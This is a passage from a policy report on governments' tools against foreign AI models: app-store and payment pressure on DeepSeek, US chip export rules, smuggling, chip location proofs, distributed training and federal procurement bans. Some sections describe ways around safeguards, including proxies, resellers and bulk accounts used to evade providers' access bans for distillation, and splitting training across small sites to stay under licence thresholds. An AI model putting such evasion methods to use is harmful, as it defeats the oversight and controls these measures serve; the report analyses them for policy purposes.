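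An Italian authority had forbidden DeepSeek to process Italians' data, but the ban doesn't seem to have stopped people in Italy from using the web version. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, later examined whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning about false answers. Its officials messaged the chatbot on 10 December 2025 and got a reply, and its decision six days later describes the web version as accessible from Italy (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek promised to show its terms in Italian to anyone with an Italian internet address, which AGCM called the site's first adaptation to any country. DeepSeek had 120 days to report on its progress and risked a fine of up to €10 million if it failed to make the changes, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026).

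South Korea's privacy commission recommended that DeepSeek stop new downloads of its app while it fixed its privacy practices. The company agreed and stopped them at 6pm on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. People who already had the app, or used DeepSeek on a computer, could keep using it. A research firm had counted about 1.2 million smartphone users in the fourth week of January. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reports that an official could only advise existing users to delete the app or keep personal information out of it.

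In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent. It estimated that this affected about 1.5 million people, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The remedies included a legal basis for future transfers and deletion of the prompts already sent abroad, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Asia Business Daily reports that the commission let DeepSeek decide when it had done enough to return.

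The app returned on 28 April after a 72-day suspension, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). By then DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it only partly accepted the recommendations. South Korea had more success than Italy because it asked for changes that DeepSeek could make easily, and offered to allow new downloads in return.

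On 6 May, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China lawful, stop them, or withdraw its app from German stores. Kamp said the company ignored the request (Matussek, *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*). On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

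An Article 16 notice obliges a store to review the app and reach a decision, but not to remove it. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that in August the app was still available, Google had said it did not intend to remove it, and Apple had not answered. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025* records that both eventually refused. It lists a complaint to the stores and possibly an out-of-court dispute procedure as the next steps. MLex's *Berlin data regulator issued €80,000 in fines in 2025* (2026) dates the annual report to 23 June 2026, almost a year after the notices.

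There is a reasonable argument for the stores' refusal. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether Apple and Google should act almost as judges in complicated privacy disputes, and warns that an app could become illegal in one EU country and stay legal in a neighbouring one. But a regulator that needs an app removed can't rely on a procedure that lets the store decide, so it needs a binding order under a law that applies to the store.

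In all three countries, people could still download the weights of R1, the model that had made the app famous, from Hugging Face. Other companies could also offer R1, and Microsoft added it to its cloud catalogue on 29 January 2025, the day the app disappeared from Italian stores. This was no problem for the privacy regulators, because someone who runs R1 on a server in Milan sends nothing to China, but it would have been a serious problem for an authority that feared what the model could do. The weights can still matter in privacy law, since personal data absorbed during training may, according to the Berlin report, be impossible to remove without retraining the model or deleting it, including every copy if the developer has published it.

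### A penalty for every user

Apple and Google could refuse Berlin's request with little immediate consequence, but the US law on TikTok made refusal extremely risky. Congress passed it in April 2024 and gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app. If ByteDance missed the deadline, American app stores could no longer distribute or update TikTok, and American hosting companies could no longer support it. Violators faced civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who had access as a result. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion, roughly nine times Apple's annual profit.

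The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January. TikTok shut itself down in the US the following evening, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. On 19 January, the day before he took office, Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement and to protect the companies that kept TikTok running. The service came back within hours. Once in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.

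TikTok's hosting companies relied on the promise, but the stores did not. They restored the app only on 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. Their caution was reasonable, because the president had suspended enforcement but the law remained in place, and a later administration might have sued them. Letters released that July show that Bondi had "irrevocably" given up the government's claims. Trump extended the delay four more times. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20%. In the year before that, the law kept TikTok out of the stores for only the first few weeks, although the Supreme Court had upheld it.

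With a similar penalty for AI apps, a store could owe up to $6 billion for carrying an app with only 1.2 million users, and no store would risk that for a free chatbot. But stores would also have reason to remove apps whose legal status was merely doubtful. The law's effect would also depend on whether each new administration was willing to enforce it. The TikTok law covers websites and desktop and mobile applications, not files of model weights, so Congress would have to write a different law to cover them.

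The network company Cloudflare saw American lookups of TikTok's internet addresses fall by as much as 85% when the service shut itself down. Lookups then recovered to about 10% below their earlier level while the app was still missing from the stores. They are an imperfect measure of use, but the difference between the two declines is large enough to suggest that removing a popular app from stores does little to reduce its existing audience, at least in the first weeks.

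### What blocks have done to use

The best-known study of an AI block concerns ChatGPT in Italy. At the end of March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed the service to users in Italy until 28 April. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, in Italy and other European countries, before and after the announcement. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians searched Google more for tools that evade blocks, and their use of one such tool rose.

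Kreitmeir and Raschky's later analysis makes the 50% figure less certain. Using daily data on more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Neither version includes data on who had been using ChatGPT, and GitHub activity is only part of a programmer's work. The safest conclusion is that the block disrupted some people's work for a few days and many soon found a way to carry on.

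Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy studied countries where OpenAI refused to offer ChatGPT, including China and Russia. They trained a classifier to recognise words ChatGPT tended to use when it edited scientific abstracts, such as "delve", and ran it on papers posted to three preprint servers. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of them, and use was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access than in countries with it. Chinese chatbots were not yet open to the general public, so they are unlikely to explain the higher use.

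This doesn't mean that the restriction increased use. Researchers who don't speak English as a first language have more reason to want their abstracts edited, and the classifier could detect only that kind of use. Scientists are also better than most people at getting round technical obstacles. The study is good evidence that the restriction failed to keep out a skilled group, but we can't infer much from it about schoolchildren or pensioners.

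The conditions in both studies no longer hold. In spring 2023, an Italian who lost access to ChatGPT had few good alternatives. In 2026, the same person could open another company's chatbot within a minute, or use a laptop to run a model better than ChatGPT was then. A block today would probably disrupt users' work less and be less effective at keeping them from using this kind of AI.

More recent figures are weaker evidence or come from outside AI. Asia Business Daily's *Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads... "Trust Only ChatGPT" Gains Reflective Benefits* reports that ChatGPT's daily users in South Korea rose from 760,766 to 829,459 after the country stopped downloads of DeepSeek. The increase doesn't show whether anyone switched because of the suspension, since the first figure is for a Sunday and the second for a Monday, when more people are at work, and ChatGPT had already been growing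 for weeks.

A 2025 study by David Lang and colleagues measured switching more carefully. When American states required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, the largest site that complied often did so by blocking the whole state. Compared with a weighted mix of other states, Google searches for that site fell by 51%, searches for a large rival that ignored the law rose by 48%, and searches for tools that can evade such blocks rose by 24%. The study measured searches rather than visits, and people may want a particular chatbot more than a particular pornography site. Still, it suggests that officials should measure use of the nearest substitute before they call a fall in traffic a success.

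### Pressure through payment firms

A payment cut-off takes away a service's income but doesn't block its users. If a government puts a company under financial sanctions, banks and card firms in that government's jurisdiction must refuse to deal with the company. More often, the pressure comes from private firms. A card network sets rules for the businesses that take its cards, and the payment processor (the firm that handles card payments for a site) tells the site to change or lose payment processing.

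Payment firms put strong pressure on Civitai, a site that hosts AI image models. In April 2025 it tightened its rules on extreme sexual content in response, but its card processor still left in May. Civitai blamed a decision to treat AI image sites that allow adult content as high-risk, even where the content was legal. The site had to find other ways for customers to pay. That month it also banned models that imitate real people, although no authority had ordered it to. Many of those models later reappeared on Hugging Face.

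Payment firms can act quickly and decisively because they can drop a customer without proving anything in court, but this also makes them a poor substitute for law. In July 2025, after complaints to its payment firms, the games site itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including legal ones, while it worked out what the firms would accept. The developers had no court or regulator to appeal to. Officials who informally ask a payment firm to act may get results they could not lawfully order, and may have no control over what else the firm drops.

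Pressure from payment firms is also slow to close a service that has savings. Suppose a site costs $800,000 a month to run and has 50,000 customers who each pay $20 a month. If it loses its card processor and only half of those customers find another way to pay, its income falls to $500,000 a month, which leaves it $300,000 short. Savings of $3 million would cover that loss for ten months. The site will probably change its rules before then, which is usually what the payment firm wants.

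Blocking payments does little to a developer that doesn't charge users. AGCM, Italy's competition authority, records that DeepSeek offers its consumer services free and doesn't run commercial advertising for them in Italy, so Italian card firms would have had few payments to stop. Blocking payments would have had more effect on DeepSeek's sales to businesses. It wouldn't affect people who download the weights, because they pay nothing.

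### When to use these measures

Before choosing these measures, officials should ask who causes the harm and how many of those people would give up when an app disappears or a page fails to load. Suppose a service has a million users and a combined block reduces use by 80%. If the harm is spread evenly among users, as it might be with a companion chatbot that gives children dangerous advice, the harm also falls by about 80%, unless they switch to something equally bad. If the harm comes from 50 skilled criminals and only two give up, the harm falls by 4%.

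Officials can estimate the first part from the service's audience and the second from similar blocks. They should then check for substitutes, including rivals that offer the same weights under another name. They also need to know what the company receiving the order would lose by refusing. Berlin's notices failed partly because Apple and Google could refuse without an immediate penalty.

These measures therefore work best against mass consumer services whose users have little skill or patience, and against developers that want to keep access to the market. They can also get a foreign developer to negotiate when a fine can't. They mostly just delay skilled users. They don't affect a company that has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own servers, because it doesn't need the app, the developer's website or a subscription.

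## Chips and computing power

Even a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has to get chips from a supplier. Governments can control chip sales far more easily than the copying of files. The United States has used this power mainly against China.

### Why chips are easier to control than files

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days requires 32,000 H200s. These come in 4,000 servers that together weigh about 500 tonnes, while the trained model's weights fit on a single drive.

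Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. Officials can count those sales and give orders to the few companies that make the chips, which they can't do with copies of a model file.

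Chip controls can slow the training of future models. They can also limit how widely people use existing ones, because every running copy needs hardware. Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes about 16 H200s, so a country with 1,600 of them can run roughly 100 copies at once, no matter how many people have the weights. But chip controls can't take back a model that has already been trained. If the US stopped all chip sales to China, existing copies of K3's weights would remain, and the chips already in China would keep working for years.

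### The rules on sales to China

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In 2026 it loosened the rules and then tightened them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | Exporters can get licences for chips of the H200's class, which officials had previously presumed they would refuse |
| 31 May 2026 | The Commerce Department confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too |
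| 19 November 2026 | Data centres abroad need a licence to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and chip sales to five more countries need one |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese companies to get a licence or stop |

The January change is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below a separate limit. TPP combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are over the 21,000 limit.

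To get a licence, an exporter must show that the sale won't delay deliveries to American customers or take up factory capacity they need. Total shipments of the chip to China can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to users in the US. The exporter must also explain how the buyer will keep out unauthorised users, and list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies then decide case by case. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory tests a sample to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application stated.

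Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a 25% import duty that President Trump placed on similar chips the day before the rule took effect. Most of these chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the US for testing, so the US government in effect collects a quarter of their value before they go on to China.

A Chinese buyer then also needs Beijing's permission. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reports that by July more Chinese companies had American licences but almost no chips had arrived. In August China let in the first Nvidia H200 chips, for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

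Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.4 billion buys about 64,000 chips. Opponents of the January rule had feared far larger sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The quarter's sales were about 2% of that number, partly because of Beijing's reluctance.

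The May guidance covered purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether the earlier rules had left a gap. If the rules had, these subsidiaries may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months.

Renting was the larger gap. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that China is renting foreign computing power equivalent to one million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, in 2026, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Congress had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act when BIS issued a rule in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides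 Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Chip purchases in five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand) now need licences unless the customer's parent company is American.

Within about two weeks, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This suggests the rule is affecting customers, although some of the business may return once licences arrive.

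The same rule formally abolished a control on exporting model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. An official who wanted to use export law to stop a company from publishing weights would now have to rely on other provisions.

### How short of chips China is

The clearest physical evidence comes from a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify the rooftop cooling equipment and calculate how much heat it could remove. They concluded that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of AI hardware. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill the three buildings already running, and arrived at a total of about 113,000 chips. These would have the computing power of 81,000 H100s,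 or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

The method can't reveal what is inside the racks, so Cottier and Bye give a wide range for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power will equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will make. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten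 times China's own HBM supply that year, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines may therefore matter as much as controls on finished chips.

Chinese developers have complained of the shortage for years. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on chips was. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January 2026 several industry leaders played down hopes of overtaking the US. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company doing so within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power and left little for research. People who want more chips have a reason to say this, but the satellite images and production figures support their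 claims.

### Strong models in spite of the shortage

Chips are not decisive, or Chinese models would be years behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within about three points of the strongest closed model on one widely used index. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it trained K3 on, so the model may have depended heavily on American hardware that was bought legally, rented or smuggled. Running K3 no longer requires American hardware. Within a day of its release, Alibaba's cloud unit and a computing platform based on Huawei's chips both had it running on their own hardware.

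RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese developers would match American models and argued that the US advantage lay in its total stock of chips. One company can gather enough chips to make an excellent model while its country lacks the hardware to run it for everyone. Chip controls may therefore be worthwhile for a government that fears millions of AI agents working for a rival state, but they help much less against a single dangerous model, because one training run is enough to produce it.

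DeepSeek's experience with Huawei chips also offers evidence for both sides. An older SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, reported that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that the company still served most of its output from Western hardware. DeepSeek now reportedly plans to put 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). In December 2026 the company said that the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported. But 160,000 chips, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, so DeepSeek could have them only if many other Chinese companies went without.

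Training a model on Chinese chips is harder than running a finished one on them, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly without failing. The food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible. A cluster of that size could have enough computing power. If the chips perform like Huawei's 910C, the cluster equals about 38,000 H100s, which could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 76 days at the efficiency Nvidia's chips achieve. Training would take longer with Huawei's less mature software.

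Critics also argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Hart reports that $532 billion of investment is planned over five years, and that some Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. The controls could eventually stop working entirely as a result, though Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

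### Smuggling

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a third country and falsify the paperwork. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, before the Justice Department broke it up. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and other AI technology to China, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, citing NBC.

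Far more chips have reached China than these cases cover. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is over a million chips, with more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, the two prosecutions account for about 71,000 chips, or 7% of the total. Estimates of smuggling are rough, but even if this one is three times too high, the known cases don't cover most of the smuggled chips.

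### Distillation

A developer short of chips can also save computing power by distilling a better model. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

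The advisory describes how they got round the American companies' bans on Chinese users. They sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. In February 2026, Anthropic had similarly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

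The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but the numbers don't support so strong a claim. A large model learns from trillions of tokens in its initial training, so billions of distilled tokens can't replace that stage. They are most useful later, when the developer teaches the model to reason and carry out tasks. Fable 5, the model the White House accused Moonshot of copying, was also available to the public for only about 18 days before K3's launch, so it could have shaped at most the last stage of K3's training.

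Chip controls don't affect distillation, because the most demanding computing takes place on the American company's servers. The company can identify its customers, watch for unusual patterns of requests and hide the model's full reasoning. Each measure makes the product a little worse for honest users, and determined buyers can still spread their requests over more accounts.

### How much delay a control buys

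The delay depends on two numbers. One is k, the factor by which the control cuts a developer's computing power. The other is g, the factor by which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability each year. Suppose an ability takes an amount of computing C today. After t years it takes C divided by gᵗ. A developer with only C/k can reach it once gᵗ equals k, so

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g.

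If a control cuts computing tenfold and methods improve threefold a year, the delay is 2.303 ÷ 1.099, or about 2.1 years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the usual source for g. It compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about four in January 2025. Gomes cites much steeper price falls, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but these are for running models, so they can't be used as estimates of g.

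| Cut in computing (k) | Delay if g = 1.8 | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 14 (Colossus 2 compared with Horinger) | 4.5 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 26 (Nvidia's 2026 output compared with Huawei's) | 5.5 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |

These figures are almost certainly too high for China. If g is three, the six-month lag that CEPS estimated for open-weight models implies a k of only 1.7. Several of the formula's assumptions may explain the difference.

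It assumes that k measures what the developer can use. Adding the million H100-equivalents that China rents abroad to Huawei's output lowers k from 26 to about 12. A company can also concentrate its chips on one training run, so its own k may be lower than the country's.

The formula also holds the developer's computing power constant after the cut. If computing power instead grows by a factor r each year, the delay becomes ln k / (ln g + ln r). Huawei's output nearly doubled in 2026. If the developer's computing power doubles each year (r = 2), a tenfold cut delays it by 1.3 years instead of 2.1.

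Distillation shortens the delay further. If it reduces the computing power a follower needs by a factor of d, k falls to k/d. Nobody has published a reliable value for d, but a guess of four, with a k of 12, a g of three and an r of two, gives a delay of about seven months. That is close to the observed lag, though other combinations of values would fit equally well. A severe chip shortage is therefore compatible with Chinese models being only months behind.

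Secrecy, by contrast, lengthens the delay. The formula assumes that new methods reach the follower immediately, which won't hold if American developers stop publishing theirs.

The value of g is also likely to change. METR estimated that the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models doubled. If the pace of efficiency gains also doubled, g would rise from three to nine and every delay in the middle column of the table would halve, so a tenfold cut would cause a delay of about one year.

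### Proving where a chip is

Smuggling works because a seller normally can't tell where a chip goes after delivery. The Chip Security Act would require some way to check where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections, statements by the company, or signals from the chip.

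Timed signals could give the strongest proof of a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and returns. Data travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres from the server. If the server were in Singapore, a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer than it is.

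This proves only a maximum distance. It wouldn't distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the Malaysian border, or reveal that someone in Beijing is using the chip. A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, broken or simply switched off. The law would have to specify what happens next, such as an inspection within a week.

Inspections need no new technology. If a buyer has resold 10% of its chips, an inspector who asks to see 30 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. But the buyer mustn't know the date in advance. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which needn't be a surprise. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement,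 which a single type of check is enough to satisfy.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology. In mid-November senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for inclusion in the annual defence bill, but it had not become law by early December.

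More ambitious checks would cover what a chip is doing. Gomes favours attestation, in which a chip issues a signed report of the software it runs, and limits on how much computing a chip can do without such a report. In principle, this could help enforce withdrawal orders, because a chip could block weights whose hash was on a list. Slightly changing the weights would evade the list, as it evades a repository's search. The more than ten million AI chips that Nvidia sold in 2025 and 2026 would also lack attestation unless an update could add it. Whoever controlled the list would have considerable power over everyone's computers.

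### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange updates after every step. Newer methods let each site train separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates with the others. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *DiLoCo* (2023) that eight groups of chips could train a small language model about as well as usual while communicating 500 times less.

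This could help a developer stay under the threshold in the November rule. About 42 data centres with 760 H200s each would together have the 32,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations. BIS anticipated the problem by counting linked data centres as one. But the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and a host in Brazil may not know that its customer is also renting in Thailand. Small sites are also hard to spot. Cottier and Bye could study Horinger because its cooling towers are visible from space, but 760 chips draw only about a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary building.

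Public attempts to train models across distant sites have so far been small. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. By the usual formula (six times parameters times training tokens), the run took about 6 × 10²² operations, or about 1/1,700 of 10²⁶. With the simplest methods, every site has to hold a complete copy of the model and the data structures used to train it, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For a model as large as K3, that is 45 terabytes, so each site would need the memory of about 320 H200s just to store it.

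A training run needs at least as many chips when it is spread out, and usually more. Spreading it out mainly weakens controls that depend on noticing a large site or a large customer. Limits on total sales still apply, so officials who expect this kind of training need records of who bought every chip and who rents it, and the countries where the data centres are need to share those records.

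## Bans on buying, possessing or using a model

Chip records can help slow the development of the next model, but they don't affect copies of a model that have already been downloaded. A government that can't reach the developer or delete those copies can still give orders to people and organisations subject to its laws. The table lists its options, roughly from narrowest to widest reach.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Can officials detect a breach? | Would the worst users obey? |
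|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | Nobody | There is nothing to breach | No |
| Procurement ban | Public agencies and their suppliers | Sometimes, if suppliers disclose what they use | It doesn't apply to them |
| Entity List designation | Anyone who supplies the listed developer | Often for chips, rarely for files and know-how | It doesn't apply to people who only download |
| Civil liability | Organisations whose use of the model causes harm | Only after the harm, if the victim can trace it | No, and most could not pay |
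| Criminal offence | Everyone in the country | Mainly when police search a device for another reason | Mostly not |

### Warnings and purchasing rules

A government can issue an advisory quickly and at little cost. In September 2025, for example, NIST's testing centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. A bank's security team might well drop the model after reading that, but a start-up with no security team probably wouldn't read it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to keep choosing the lower upfront cost, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

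Governments have more control over their own purchases. American states moved first. In February 2025, Virginia's governor barred state employees and contractors from using DeepSeek's AI on state equipment, and barred everyone from using it over state wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A network administrator can enforce the ban against DeepSeek's app by watching for traffic to its servers, but this method can't detect a copy of the weights on a laptop, which sends no such traffic.

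### The federal order against DeepSeek

The federal government followed on 24 July 2026, when Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered DeepSeek removed from civilian agencies. The public learned of the order only on 20 October, when the department published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which a council of federal agencies reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Homeland Security can then act on the recommendation for civilian agencies, Defense for its own agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

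Under the DHS order described in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also immediately remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception. The order does not cover national security systems, although a law passed in December 2025 had already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The order also does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

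An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days and give a compelling justification, such as harm to a critical mission. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides whether to grant it. Until removal is complete, the order only encourages agencies to monitor their traffic and flag unusual activity.

The order does not specify when the 60 days begin. If they ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published. In that case, a supplier that had not heard about the order from its customer could have missed the chance to help the agency prepare a request. If they ran from publication, agencies have until 19 December.

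DeepSeek has little chance of overturning the order. Challenges under the act go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court has already read the act broadly in upholding the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

### What counts as a "DeepSeek implementation"

The order does not define this phrase, and its reach depends on what the phrase means. Most of the risks the order describes come from DeepSeek's own service, which collects personal data and may send prompts to China. But the order also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and that concern would apply even if the weights ran on an American server.

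| What the supplier does | Covered? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sends requests to DeepSeek's servers | Yes | Data goes to China |
| Runs DeepSeek's weights in the US | Almost certainly | Flaws in the model |
| Runs a derivative of those weights | Probably | Some of the same flaws |
| Runs another model trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Unclear | Perhaps some learned behaviour |
| Used DeepSeek to help write ordinary software | Possibly, given the words "developed using" | Flaws in the code, which others can inspect |

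DeepSeek has blurred these categories. In January 2025 it published six smaller models, made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1. A supplier using one of the Llama versions therefore has an American model that was trained to reason using a Chinese model's outputs.

The act's first order, which excluded the Swiss software company Acronis from intelligence contracts in 2025, created a similar problem for contractors. According to National Law Review, they had to guess what counted as prohibited "use". The standard contract clause for these orders requires a "reasonable inquiry" into what a supplier sells or uses, but defines this as a search of information the company already has and does not require an audit. A supplier could therefore honestly report that it had found nothing if it had never asked its software vendor which model the vendor uses.

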